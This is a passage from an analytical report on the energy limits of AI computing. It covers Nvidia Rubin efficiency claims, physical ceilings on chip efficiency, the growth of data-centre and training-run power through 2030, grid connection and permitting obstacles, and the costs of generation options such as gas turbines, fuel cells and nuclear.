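| Training a very large model, Nvidia's projection | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Tokens at the same speed per user | up to 10 |

The training figure comes from Nvidia's projection that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month. Since each Rubin GPU draws 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power, the energy used would fall by a factor of two to three, about the same as the gain in arithmetic operations per joule.

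Tokens are different because the comparison holds the speed for each user constant. In each round, the GPUs produce one token for every user. To do this they have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about the same time for one user as for many. Suppose an old system needs 8 milliseconds per round plus 0.1 milliseconds per user, and a new system that draws the same power is twice as fast at everything. The new system then needs 4 milliseconds per round plus 0.05 milliseconds per user.

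| Tokens per second for each user | Time per round | Users on the old system | Users on the new system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 ms | 420 | 920 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| 118 | 8.5 ms | 5 | 90 | 18 |

The old system can serve hardly any users close to its top speed, so the ratio there can be arbitrarily large. Beyond 125 tokens per second, the ratio is infinite. The new system is the same in every row, and only the speed that its users demand changes.

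The first measurement came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia publicised it on 21 July 2026. CoreWeave ran the model DeepSeek R1 on both systems. Rubin was ahead at every speed, and the gap peaked near tenfold in the middle of the range. Both systems used 4-bit numbers and the same software optimisations, so a difference in precision does not explain the gap. CoreWeave calls the result a gain per megawatt, but it describes the chart as showing throughput per GPU. If that description is right, the gain per megawatt is between five- and sevenfold, because a Rubin GPU draws more power.

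Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* makes a later and larger claim, that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. Nvidia took the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not finished reviewing them. The article also says that the GB300 is up to 15 times better than the H100's generation. The two figures cannot be multiplied, because the maxima may not occur at the same speed per user. Their product would make Rubin 450 times better than a chip from 2022, while its peak arithmetic per joule has risen only five- to sevenfold, even counting the move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

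A tenfold gain in the middle of the range is valuable to an operator whose customers will pay for fast answers, but a forecaster estimating how much computing a gigawatt will supply should use the factor of about two.

### Landauer's limit and the cost of moving data

Physics sets a floor under the energy of ordinary computing. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

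energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase roughly 250 million bits at that minimum.

No conventional chip can come near this floor, because its switches have to be reliable. Heat jostles the electrons, and the chance that it flips a switch falls exponentially with the energy holding the switch in place. The H100's transistors switch about 10¹⁹ times a second in total, if a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle. At an energy of 40 × k × T per switch, heat would cause about 60 errors a second, and at 60 × k × T, about one every three months. A dependable switch therefore needs nearly a hundred times the Landauer minimum.

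Moving data costs far more than this today. Ho and colleagues collected rough figures for current hardware, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 pJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 pJ |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of using it once. A chip therefore has to reuse each number many times to be efficient, which it cannot do when it runs a language model for a single user. Reading a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so memory adds 10 picojoules to each operation. At peak speed, Rubin uses about 0.06 picojoules in total for a 4-bit operation. The memory energy per operation falls to that level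 only when each reading serves nearly 200 users. More efficient arithmetic circuits therefore save little energy in a system that serves few users at a time.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule a conventional chip could ever perform, using 4-bit numbers to get an optimistic bound. They added the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

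energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range instead of a single value:

- **Energy per switch** runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, based on earlier studies of how reliable a switch has to be.
- **Switches per operation** run from 30 to 3,000. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. The upper figure allows for control circuits, which in the H100 seem to multiply the number of transistors about tenfold. The researchers assumed one charged wire per switch.
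- **Capacitance per length** runs from a tenth of today's value to today's value, which industry roadmaps had not lowered between 2007 and 2022.
- **Wire length** per switch runs from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, in proportion to how far transistors might still shrink.
- **Voltage** runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

Leakage came out too small to matter. The ranges for the wires alone are so wide that their extremes are more than five orders of magnitude apart. (The paper's table prints the most favourable extreme ten times too low, though its text has the right size.)

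The researchers then drew random values from all the ranges many times, treating each order of magnitude as equally likely, and sometimes let the values rise and fall together. The typical result was 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Doubling the number of bits roughly quadruples the circuitry a multiplier needs, so the same ceiling at 16 bits is about 290 trillion operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their summary, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

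The same ceiling can be compared with Rubin at each precision:

| Precision | Ceiling (trillion operations per joule) | Rubin | Factor left | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 130 to 170 | 7.0 to 7.4 |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 120 to 155 | 6.9 to 7.3 |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 15 to 19 | 240 to 310 | 7.9 to 8.3 |

One standard deviation is 2.3 doublings, so about five to ten doublings remain. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years, as it has for 8-bit arithmetic since 2020, chips would reach the middle estimate in 16 to 19 years. At the slower pace of 16-bit arithmetic, they would take 28 to 38 years.

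The middle estimate is probably too generous. It assumes a typical voltage of about 0.24 volts, because it draws values evenly across orders of magnitude. Chips still run at 0.6 to 0.8 volts, and according to one study that Ho and colleagues cite, practical circuits need at least 0.5. At 0.5 volts the wires would use four times as much energy as at 0.24, which removes up to two doublings. The industry's 2001 roadmap was far too optimistic about voltage, and there is little sign that lowering it is easier now. The estimate also leaves out reading from main memory, which already dominates some AI work.

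*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a talk by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, put conventional chips within about a factor of ten of their limit, or a little over three doublings. The talk promoted an alternative to conventional chips, so its speakers had a reason to stress how near the limit is. It also concerned the energy used by the basic devices, whereas Ho and colleagues also allow for more efficient designs. A range of four to seven doublings would reflect both sources.

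Even a hard ceiling on operations per joule would leave room for very large computations. Ho and colleagues calculated that, at their ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic, a year of the world's entire energy use would be enough for about 10³⁵ operations, or about ten billion times the number used to train GPT-4. The supply of energy would limit computations long before they reached that size.

### Reversible, analogue and brain-inspired hardware

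Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer would erase almost none, and would recover the energy stored in its circuits instead of turning it into heat. Conventional chips connect each wire abruptly to the supply, which wastes half the energy drawn. If the voltage rises gradually instead, the loss is inversely proportional to the time taken. A rise lasting 20 times the circuit's natural response time loses about a tenth as much energy as an abrupt connection.

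Measured savings are still small. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that its first test chip recovered part of the energy in its circuits, for a net saving of less than half. The larger obstacle is cost, as in Veedrac's trade-off. If a reversible chip cost as much as an H100, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation, a buyer would need ten of them to match one H100, spending an extra $270,000 to save $2,700 of electricity over five years. Silicon would have to become far cheaper relative to power for reversible computing to be economical, but AI chips have become more expensive relative to power.

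Analogue hardware represents numbers as physical quantities such as currents or brightness, so merging two currents in one wire adds two numbers. Microsoft researchers described an optical machine of this kind in *Nature* in 2025 and estimated that it could reach 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. That would be 50 to 65 times Rubin's efficiency. But the estimate is for a much larger machine than the one they built, which handled only a few hundred weights at once. Analogue results are also noisy, and converting them to digital form and back takes energy that is easy to overlook in small demonstrations.

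Brain-inspired chips keep memory beside the arithmetic and send signals only when something changes, which reduces the energy used to move data. Cannell thought such hardware might eventually be more efficient than the brain but would run current AI models badly. The results so far support him. In 2025, researchers ran a language model on Intel's Loihi 2, but the model had been redesigned to avoid the matrix multiplications that GPUs are good at. It produced tokens up to three times as fast as a conventional model on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy. The model had 370 million parameters, a few thousandths of a percent of the number Nvidia assumes in its projection for training on Rubin.

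## 2020 to 2026: more chips, larger sites and the supply of electricity

Total computing is the product of the number of chips, the watts per chip and the operations per joule. Since 2020 the number of chips has grown fastest of the three. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took 4.8 megawatts and training xAI's Grok 3 in 2025 took 110 megawatts, about 23 times as much. The earliest model in Epoch AI's table, an image model from 2011, took 390 watts.

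These figures are estimates, not meter readings. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group multiplies four numbers:

training power = number of chips × watts per chip × server overhead × power usage effectiveness

The server overhead, 1.82, is the ratio of an eight-H100 server's rated power to that of its GPUs. Power usage effectiveness covers cooling and losses in the building. Epoch AI assumes it fell from 1.23 in 2008 to 1.08 in 2025.

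The number of chips can be calculated from the total power. For Grok 3, dividing 110 megawatts by 700 watts, 1.82 and 1.08 gives about 80,000 H100s. GPT-3's chips were V100s, which Nvidia sold in 300-watt and 250-watt versions, so 4.8 megawatts corresponds to about 7,800 of the 300-watt version, which the table uses, or about 9,400 of the 250-watt version.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Grok 3 (2025) | Ratio |
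|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 7,800 | about 80,000 | 10.2 |
| Watts per chip | 300 | 700 | 2.3 |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.125 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Training power | 4.8 MW | 110 MW | 23 |

With 80,000 chips of 300 watts, xAI would have drawn 47 megawatts, still about ten times GPT-3's power. With only 7,800 H100s, it would have drawn 11 megawatts. With the 250-watt V100, the ratios become 8.5 for the number of chips and 2.8 for the watts per chip.

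The count of 80,000 is probably too low. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts. That would be 31 times GPT-3's power. The whole increase over the estimate based on 80,000 chips would come from more chips and more overhead, not from more watts per chip.

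Power per chip rose by nearly 20 percent a year between these two models. Epoch AI's figure of only a few percent a year is an average since 2011, and for much of that time developers trained on chips of 250 to 300 watts.

GPT-3 is also an awkward starting point because its hardware drew an unusually large amount of power for its time. Google's PaLM, published two years later, took eight times as many operations to train but drew only 2 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that training power for the leading models has grown 2.1-fold a year since 2010, slightly faster than the 1.9-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3.

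The number of operations grew far more than the power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took about 1,100 times as many operations as training GPT-3. More chips contributed a factor of 10.2, more watts per chip 2.3, and more operations per joule 3.4 (from 0.42 trillion at 16 bits on the V100 to 1.4 trillion on the H100). Together, these factors multiply to about 80. The remaining factor of about 14 must come from longer training and any change in how fully the developers used the chips. EPRI estimates that Grok 3 may have trained for around 120 days, so GPT-3 would have needed a week or two.

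### Sites of a gigawatt

In January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer, at 13 megawatts. By 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis had the highest, at 280 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

The largest site in November 2026 had about four times the power capacity of Colossus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824, close to the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. The site figures cover only computing equipment, and cooling and losses add another 20 to 40 percent at peak. Epoch AI infers many of the figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80 percent of its estimates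 to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong.

Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first in computing, although another site has more power. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its computing equipment uses about 640 watts per H100-equivalent, half of what a real H100 and its share of the server need.

Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing per watt at the largest sites improved by about 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate for AI hardware.

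Known plans fall short of that pace. Another 18 months of doubling every 10 months would take the record to about 3,600 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for that date is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts. Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction has not started, and companies have built some of the largest in under two years, so a bigger one could still be ready in time if construction starts soon.

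The estimate by Epoch AI that all AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts depends on its multiplier of 2.5 for everything besides the chips. Epoch AI derives a very similar multiplier in three steps, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems:

- The other parts of the server raise the GPUs' power by a factor of 1.53.
- Network switches and other equipment outside the servers add a factor of 1.14.
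- Cooling, lighting and losses add a factor of 1.4 at peak.

Together these factors mean that a site needs 2.44 watts for each watt of rated GPU power. A GPU rated at 1,200 watts therefore needs about 2.9 kilowatts of site power, and only 41 percent of a site's power reaches the GPUs.

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from 270 in 2020, according to International Energy Agency figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. The 2025 total is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. The share is higher in the US, where data centres use about 7 percent of the country's electricity and caused about half of its growth in demand in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*.

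### The forecast for 2030

In August 2025 EPRI forecast that the largest single training run would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI, which did the analysis, calculated the growth from three other rates:

growth in power = growth in operations / (growth in training time × growth in operations per joule)

A longer run needs less power because it spreads the same work over more days. For recent years, the formula gives 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year. For the years to 2030, the researchers assumed:

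- **Operations** would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9.
- **Training time** would grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Leading runs already took about 100 days, and earlier research had concluded that a run longer than 14 or 15 months makes no sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model.
- **Operations per joule** would grow by 33 to 52 percent a year. The upper figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

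They drew values at random from these ranges and got growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with 2.6 in the middle. The middle is higher than the historical rate mainly because training time can no longer absorb as much of the growth. Starting from the 80 megawatts that their trend line gives for early 2025, the rates lead to these figures:

| Growth per year | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
|---|---|---|
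| 2.2-fold | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 2.6-fold | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2.9-fold | 2.0 GW | 16.4 GW |

Starting from Grok 3's 150 megawatts instead would nearly double every number. EPRI also lists more serious weaknesses. The three rates depend on one another. A company that can't train for longer may accept fewer operations, and more efficient chips may lead to larger runs instead of lower power. The calculation also sets no limit on the electricity supply, and EPRI doubts that anyone could obtain 10 gigawatts for one run by 2030.

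The power draw of disclosed training runs has grown more slowly than forecast. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the record in Epoch AI's data was still only about twenty times GPT-3's power by August 2026, so no model with a known power draw had passed Grok 3. Even at 2.2-fold growth a year, the record would have reached about 280 megawatts by then. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because most developers no longer disclose their hardware and a model appears months after its training starts.

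Site construction supports the forecast better, although some sites are behind schedule. EPRI listed Abilene at 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. The site's 824 megawatts of computing equipment in November come to roughly 1 to 1.15 gigawatts when cooling and losses are included. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana was to have 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave January 2028 as the expected date for even its first phase.

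A training run of 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 therefore looks feasible if a developer is willing to devote most of a site to it. But companies often share sites, and Colossus 2 serves four, including Anthropic. The upper end for 2030, 16 gigawatts, looks much less likely because it would fill five or six campuses of Fairwater's planned size. Developers can spread a run across several sites, as Google did when it trained its Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area, but the greater distances slow the exchange of results.

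EPRI's forecast of total AI power may be too low. It started from 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025 and, at the recent growth rate of 64 percent a year, reached 120 in 2030. On that path, the total would not pass 30 gigawatts until 2027, but by Epoch AI's count, the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed about that much. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts every chip sold as if it were running at full power and allows more overhead than EPRI does. With EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per H100, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 26 gigawatts.

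### Connections, equipment and permits

A company that wants to build a large data centre normally applies to the local utility for a connection. The utility works out whether its lines, substations and power plants can meet the extra demand in the busiest hour of the year, and what it must build if they can't. Applicants wait in a queue for the result. In Memphis, xAI's first 150 megawatts were about 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand, according to EPRI. When the company doubled the site, it ran gas generators until the grid could supply the rest of the power.

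Some applications lengthen the queue but never lead to a data centre. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) mentions "phantom data centers", for which developers request power without firm plans to build. If a developer wants one 500-megawatt site and applies in four places, utilities see 2,000 megawatts of demand and may plan lines for all of it. Totals of requested power are therefore a poor forecast of consumption. Canary Media reports that S&P Global forecasts US data-centre demand could nearly triple by 2030, and that other analysts warn developers may delay or drop a meaningful share of their projects.

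Getting equipment also takes time. A gigawatt site needs large transformers to reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level the building can use, and the utility may need new power plants, often with gas turbines. A few manufacturers build these transformers and turbines to order, and buyers can wait years for delivery. There are few good public figures on how much these waits delay AI sites. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog, repeats industry estimates of an 11-gigawatt backlog and of power-related delays at about half of all data-centre projects worldwide, but the second figure in particular could include anything from a month's delay to a cancellation.

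Many developers now plan their own power plants to avoid the queue for grid connections. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, about six times what all AI chips sold through 2025 would need, but few of these plants exist yet.

A developer with power and equipment still needs permission to build, and US public opinion has turned against data centres. In a Gallup survey of March 2026, 71 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The same page cites a Pew survey in which 54 percent called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

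On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry lost nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

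States have begun to act too. In July 2026, Governor Hochul of New York issued an executive order on the largest data centres. The Seneca nation and the Sierra Club are fighting in court against the developer of a planned 500-megawatt site near the nation's land, and the state had still not decided whether the order covers that site, according to a Guardian story summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

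So far, opposition has affected where companies build more than how much they build. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, published three days after the vote, found that many very large sites were still going ahead. But a developer who loses one site must usually start again with a new utility and a new connection queue, so local refusals add to connection delays.

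### More chips within the same megawatts

An operator who can't get more power can try to waste less of it. In a typical case NVIDIA examined, 60 of a site's 100 megawatts go to useful AI work. The facility's own needs take 20, 10 are lost in the racks, and 10 are wasted when the system fails, restarts or saves its progress.

Operators also reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at the same time, although the racks rarely do. Nvidia's DSX MaxLPS system measures how much power each GPU and rack draws and reallocates the unused part of the reserved power to racks that can use it. If the total draw approaches the site's limit, the software lowers the power caps on individual GPUs. In Nvidia's example, racks with a combined budget of 540 kilowatts leave 170 kilowatts unused, which is enough for another rack.

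Warm cooling water saves power in a similar way. A site has to reserve enough power to run its chillers on the hottest day. Because Rubin racks accept water at 45 degrees Celsius, the chillers rarely have to run, and with suitable wiring the operator can run GPUs on the reserved power for much of the year.

When Nvidia tested the system on language model inference, it could reserve 90 kilowatts per GB200 rack instead of 125, and 101 per Rubin rack instead of 136, with no loss of output. The same power supply can therefore support 39 percent more GB200 racks or 35 percent more Rubin racks. But the Rubin test began from a light load, since 136 kilowatts is well below the rack's two power settings of about 190 and 230 kilowatts.

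Nvidia's claim of up to 40 percent more Rubin GPUs is a projection, and the company notes that testing on Rubin was still in progress. Its planning example has 400 GPUs per megawatt, with 10 percent of the power going to cooling and losses, which works out at 164 kilowatts per rack. If a site reserved the full 230 kilowatts for each rack, it would have enough power for only 71 racks instead of 100, and going from 71 to 100 is the 40 percent gain that Nvidia claims. Training keeps all racks busy at the same time, which leaves less unused power to share, so Nvidia advises owners of training sites to build space for all the racks but fill only some of them at first.

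A gain of 40 percent equals about five months of growth at the rate the largest sites have been expanding, and operators can get most of it only once. Better buildings offer little more, because power usage effectiveness cannot fall below 1 and EPRI puts Google's average at 1.1, which leaves at most 9 percent to save. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that companies across the industry offset growing demand for years by moving work from inefficient server rooms to efficient cloud data centres, but AI labs start out in the efficient ones.

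### Delay and price

People who expect electricity to limit AI point mainly to delays in supplying it. A company can order chips and put up a building in less than two years, but it can't make a utility finish a transmission line in that time. Tom's Hardware calls the power an operator can bring to the building and its racks the "ultimate constraint" on the chips inside.

People who doubt that the supply of electricity is a limit point to how little electricity costs compared with the chips and buildings that use it. One GPU in a GB200 system is rated at 1,200 watts. It draws 1,836 watts when its share of the server is included, and the site needs 2.93 kilowatts to run it. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing equipment. The GPU's share is about $55,000 for equipment and $26,000 for the building, its power and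 cooling systems, and the land. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest 15, the GPU runs at full power all year, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, then the electricity costs about $2,050 a year, compared with about $12,700 a year for the equipment and site.

| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $11,000 |
| Building, power and cooling systems, land | $1,700 |
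| Electricity (25,700 kWh) | $2,050 |
| Total | about $14,800 |

Electricity makes up 14 percent of the total cost. The true share is probably lower, because the calculation leaves out interest and staff, and chips don't run at full power all year. If the price of electricity tripled, the total cost would rise by 28 percent. That is a substantial increase, but when a GPU sits idle for lack of power, it and its building together lose about $1,060 in value every month, as much as its electricity costs for half a year.

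Both arguments are sound and conflict less than they seem to. Electricity's low share of costs means that a high price won't stop an AI company from building, but the company may still be unable to get the power this year. If anything, the low share explains why the queues are so long, since every developer is willing to pay the normal price and many would pay several times as much. How much the supply of electricity limits building depends on how much sooner a developer can get power by paying more, whether by moving to another region or by building a plant on site.

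National supply is a weaker reason for concern. EPRI puts total US generating capacity at around 1,300 gigawatts, so the 50 gigawatts it expects US AI to need by 2030 would be about 4 percent of that. The largest sites also kept growing throughout the past two years, and electricity has so far mainly affected when and where sites are built.

### Chips and money

Power is useful only to a company that can also get chips and pay for them. Scaling forecasts have given different estimates of how fast computing can grow within these limits.

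| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Power of the largest site since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |
| Power of the largest training run to 2030, EPRI's forecast | 2.2- to 2.9-fold |
| Total AI power, recent trend according to EPRI | 1.64-fold |
| AI chip production to 2030, estimate cited by EPRI | 1.3- to 2-fold, most likely 1.7 |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies, 2025 to 2026 | about 2-fold |

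The power used by the largest training run cannot grow faster than total AI power forever. In EPRI's mid-range forecast, the largest run's share of all AI power rises from about 1 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2030. Five more years at the same rates would bring it to about 80 percent. Even with enough electricity, the largest runs would have to slow by the mid-2030s to the growth rate of the whole industry, which depends on chip production.

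*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the largest systems already contain more than 100,000 chips and billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, the 4 to 16 gigawatts that EPRI projects for the largest training run in 2030 would cost between $164 billion and $656 billion. The upper figure is about four-fifths of the combined investment that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle planned for 2026.

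Those five companies raised their capital spending from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects over $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in. If all of that went into AI campuses, it would pay for nearly 20 gigawatts. He estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the US by 2032, which together with later projects would cost an average of 3.6 percent of GDP each year, a larger share than the railways, electrification or the highways took. To pay for these projects, companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, which spread the cost but leave lenders exposed to losses if chips lose value faster than expected.

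A lack of money has not yet stopped the growth. In August 2026 Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. According to EPRI, Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast that AI investment would grow by only 5 percent a year, from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. The five companies' total for 2026 is already far above that forecast, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI.

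Some forecasters still expect a sharp slowdown between 2028 and 2030, when a single training system would cost more than the largest companies can add to their budgets each year. If spending on the largest systems then grew by 10 percent a year and computing per dollar by 40 percent, their computing would grow about 1.5-fold a year (1.1 × 1.4), instead of about 3.5-fold as in recent years. A thousandfold increase would take 16 years instead of five and a half. EPRI also considers it almost certain that fourfold annual growth in training will end by the 2030s.

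The timing depends on revenue. If customers pay enough for AI to support another doubling of investment, chip production and grid connections will limit growth more than funding does. If they don't, companies will order fewer chips and withdraw some of their applications for power, which will shorten the queues for grid connections even if no new transmission lines are built.

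## New generation and energy storage for data centres, 2024 to 2026

More electricity lets a site run more chips, but it does not make each chip easier to cool or supply with current, or raise its operations per joule. An extra 100 megawatts of site power can run about 34,000 more GPUs of Nvidia's GB200 generation, at 2.93 kilowatts each including overhead.

Cheaper electricity changes less, because electricity makes up about 14 percent of the yearly cost of a GB200 GPU. If it were free, the same budget would pay for about 16 percent more GPUs.

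Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a research firm that tracks energy projects, estimates in *Bypassing the Grid* that an AI data centre brings in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or about $1,100 to $1,400 for each megawatt-hour it uses. Chips, buildings and electricity cost about $580 per megawatt-hour on the figures used earlier. A year's delay in getting power therefore costs a developer about as much as paying double for electricity for seven to ten years.

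Nvidia's chief executive has put the loss much higher, at $10 billion for every quarter that a gigawatt site is late, according to 董's report for a Chinese financial news site, *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元*. That is $40 billion a year, three to four times Thomas's estimate, though Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips.

### Cost and delivery time

Analysts usually compare power plants by levelised cost, the constant price per megawatt-hour at which a new plant covers its costs, including interest and the owners' profit, over its lifetime. Most of the costs in this table come from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an investment bank's yearly survey of US costs, and exclude subsidies. The survey assumes that builders borrow 60 percent of the money at 8 percent interest and that owners expect a 12 percent return on the rest.

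| Source | Construction or delivery time | Cost per MWh | Running for data centres in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 24 months, plus the wait for turbines | $51 to $129 | Part of the on-site gas total, nearly 4 GW in the US |
| Simple gas turbines on site | Months for mobile units | $65 to $83, estimated below | Most of that total |
| Fuel cells on site | About two months after approval, according to one maker | Not in Lazard's survey | A small part of that total |
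| Solar with four-hour batteries | 12 months | $61 to $156 | Mostly bought through the grid |
| Restarted reactor | Several years | about $71 | No restart for a data-centre customer planned before 2027 |
| New large reactor | 84 months | $175 to $255 | None built for data centres |
| New small reactor | 2030 or later | about $214 | None |
| Fusion | 2028 at the earliest, by contract | No operating plant to price | None |

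A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, so it burns about 37 percent less fuel per megawatt-hour than a simple turbine. Most of these plants need large turbines that are in short supply. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and that the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the US market. Plants that would open after 2028 are quoted at $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt, compared with $1,450 to $2,100 for plants under construction now. At those prices, Lazard estimates that power costs about $107 per megawatt-hour.

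Data-centre developers have turned to whatever other generating equipment they can buy. Thomas found that this includes truck-mounted generators, turbines designed for aircraft and warships, ship engines and refurbished industrial turbines. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

Lazard puts the cost of electricity from simple turbines at $144 to $276 per megawatt-hour, but it assumes that they run for only 10 to 15 percent of the year, at times of peak demand. A data centre would run them almost continuously. Spreading the same yearly costs over 90 percent of the hours lowers the cost to $57 to $69. A site with no grid connection also needs spare turbines, and buying 50 percent more turbines raises the cost to $65 to $83.

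The extra fuel that simple turbines burn costs little compared with a delay. At Lazard's gas price, it comes to about $115 million a year for a gigawatt, or roughly 1 percent of the revenue Thomas estimates for a site of that size.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centres, told investors in October 2026 that it had delivered power to an Oracle site in Utah in less than two months. It said that planners approved a project in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius within three months of the contract, and that the first power was ready two months later. Bloom also says that its product needs no air-pollution permit. Bloom chose these examples, and first power may be only a small part of an order, but the company is clearly delivering equipment, as its reported revenue rose 138 percent in a year, to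 $1.24 billion for the quarter.

The price of electricity from a new reactor depends heavily on the cost of capital. Lazard's average for new US nuclear power is $215 per megawatt-hour when capital costs 7.7 percent a year after tax. At 4.2 percent it falls to $130, while combined-cycle gas falls only from $90 to $74. A technology company that can raise money cheaply therefore has more reason to finance a reactor than an ordinary power company. But Lazard bases its nuclear figures on the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It also estimates that construction takes seven years, which is longer than most AI chips stay in use.

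The US Energy Information Administration warns in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* that direct comparisons of levelised cost across technologies are misleading. A solar farm sells most of its power around noon, while a data centre also needs power at night. Lazard partly corrects for this by adding the cost of enough other capacity to cover the times when a solar or wind farm cannot be relied on. In PJM, the largest US grid region, planners count only 12 percent of a solar farm's capacity toward meeting peak demand. Covering the rest raises solar's cost in the region from $86 to $123 per megawatt-hour.

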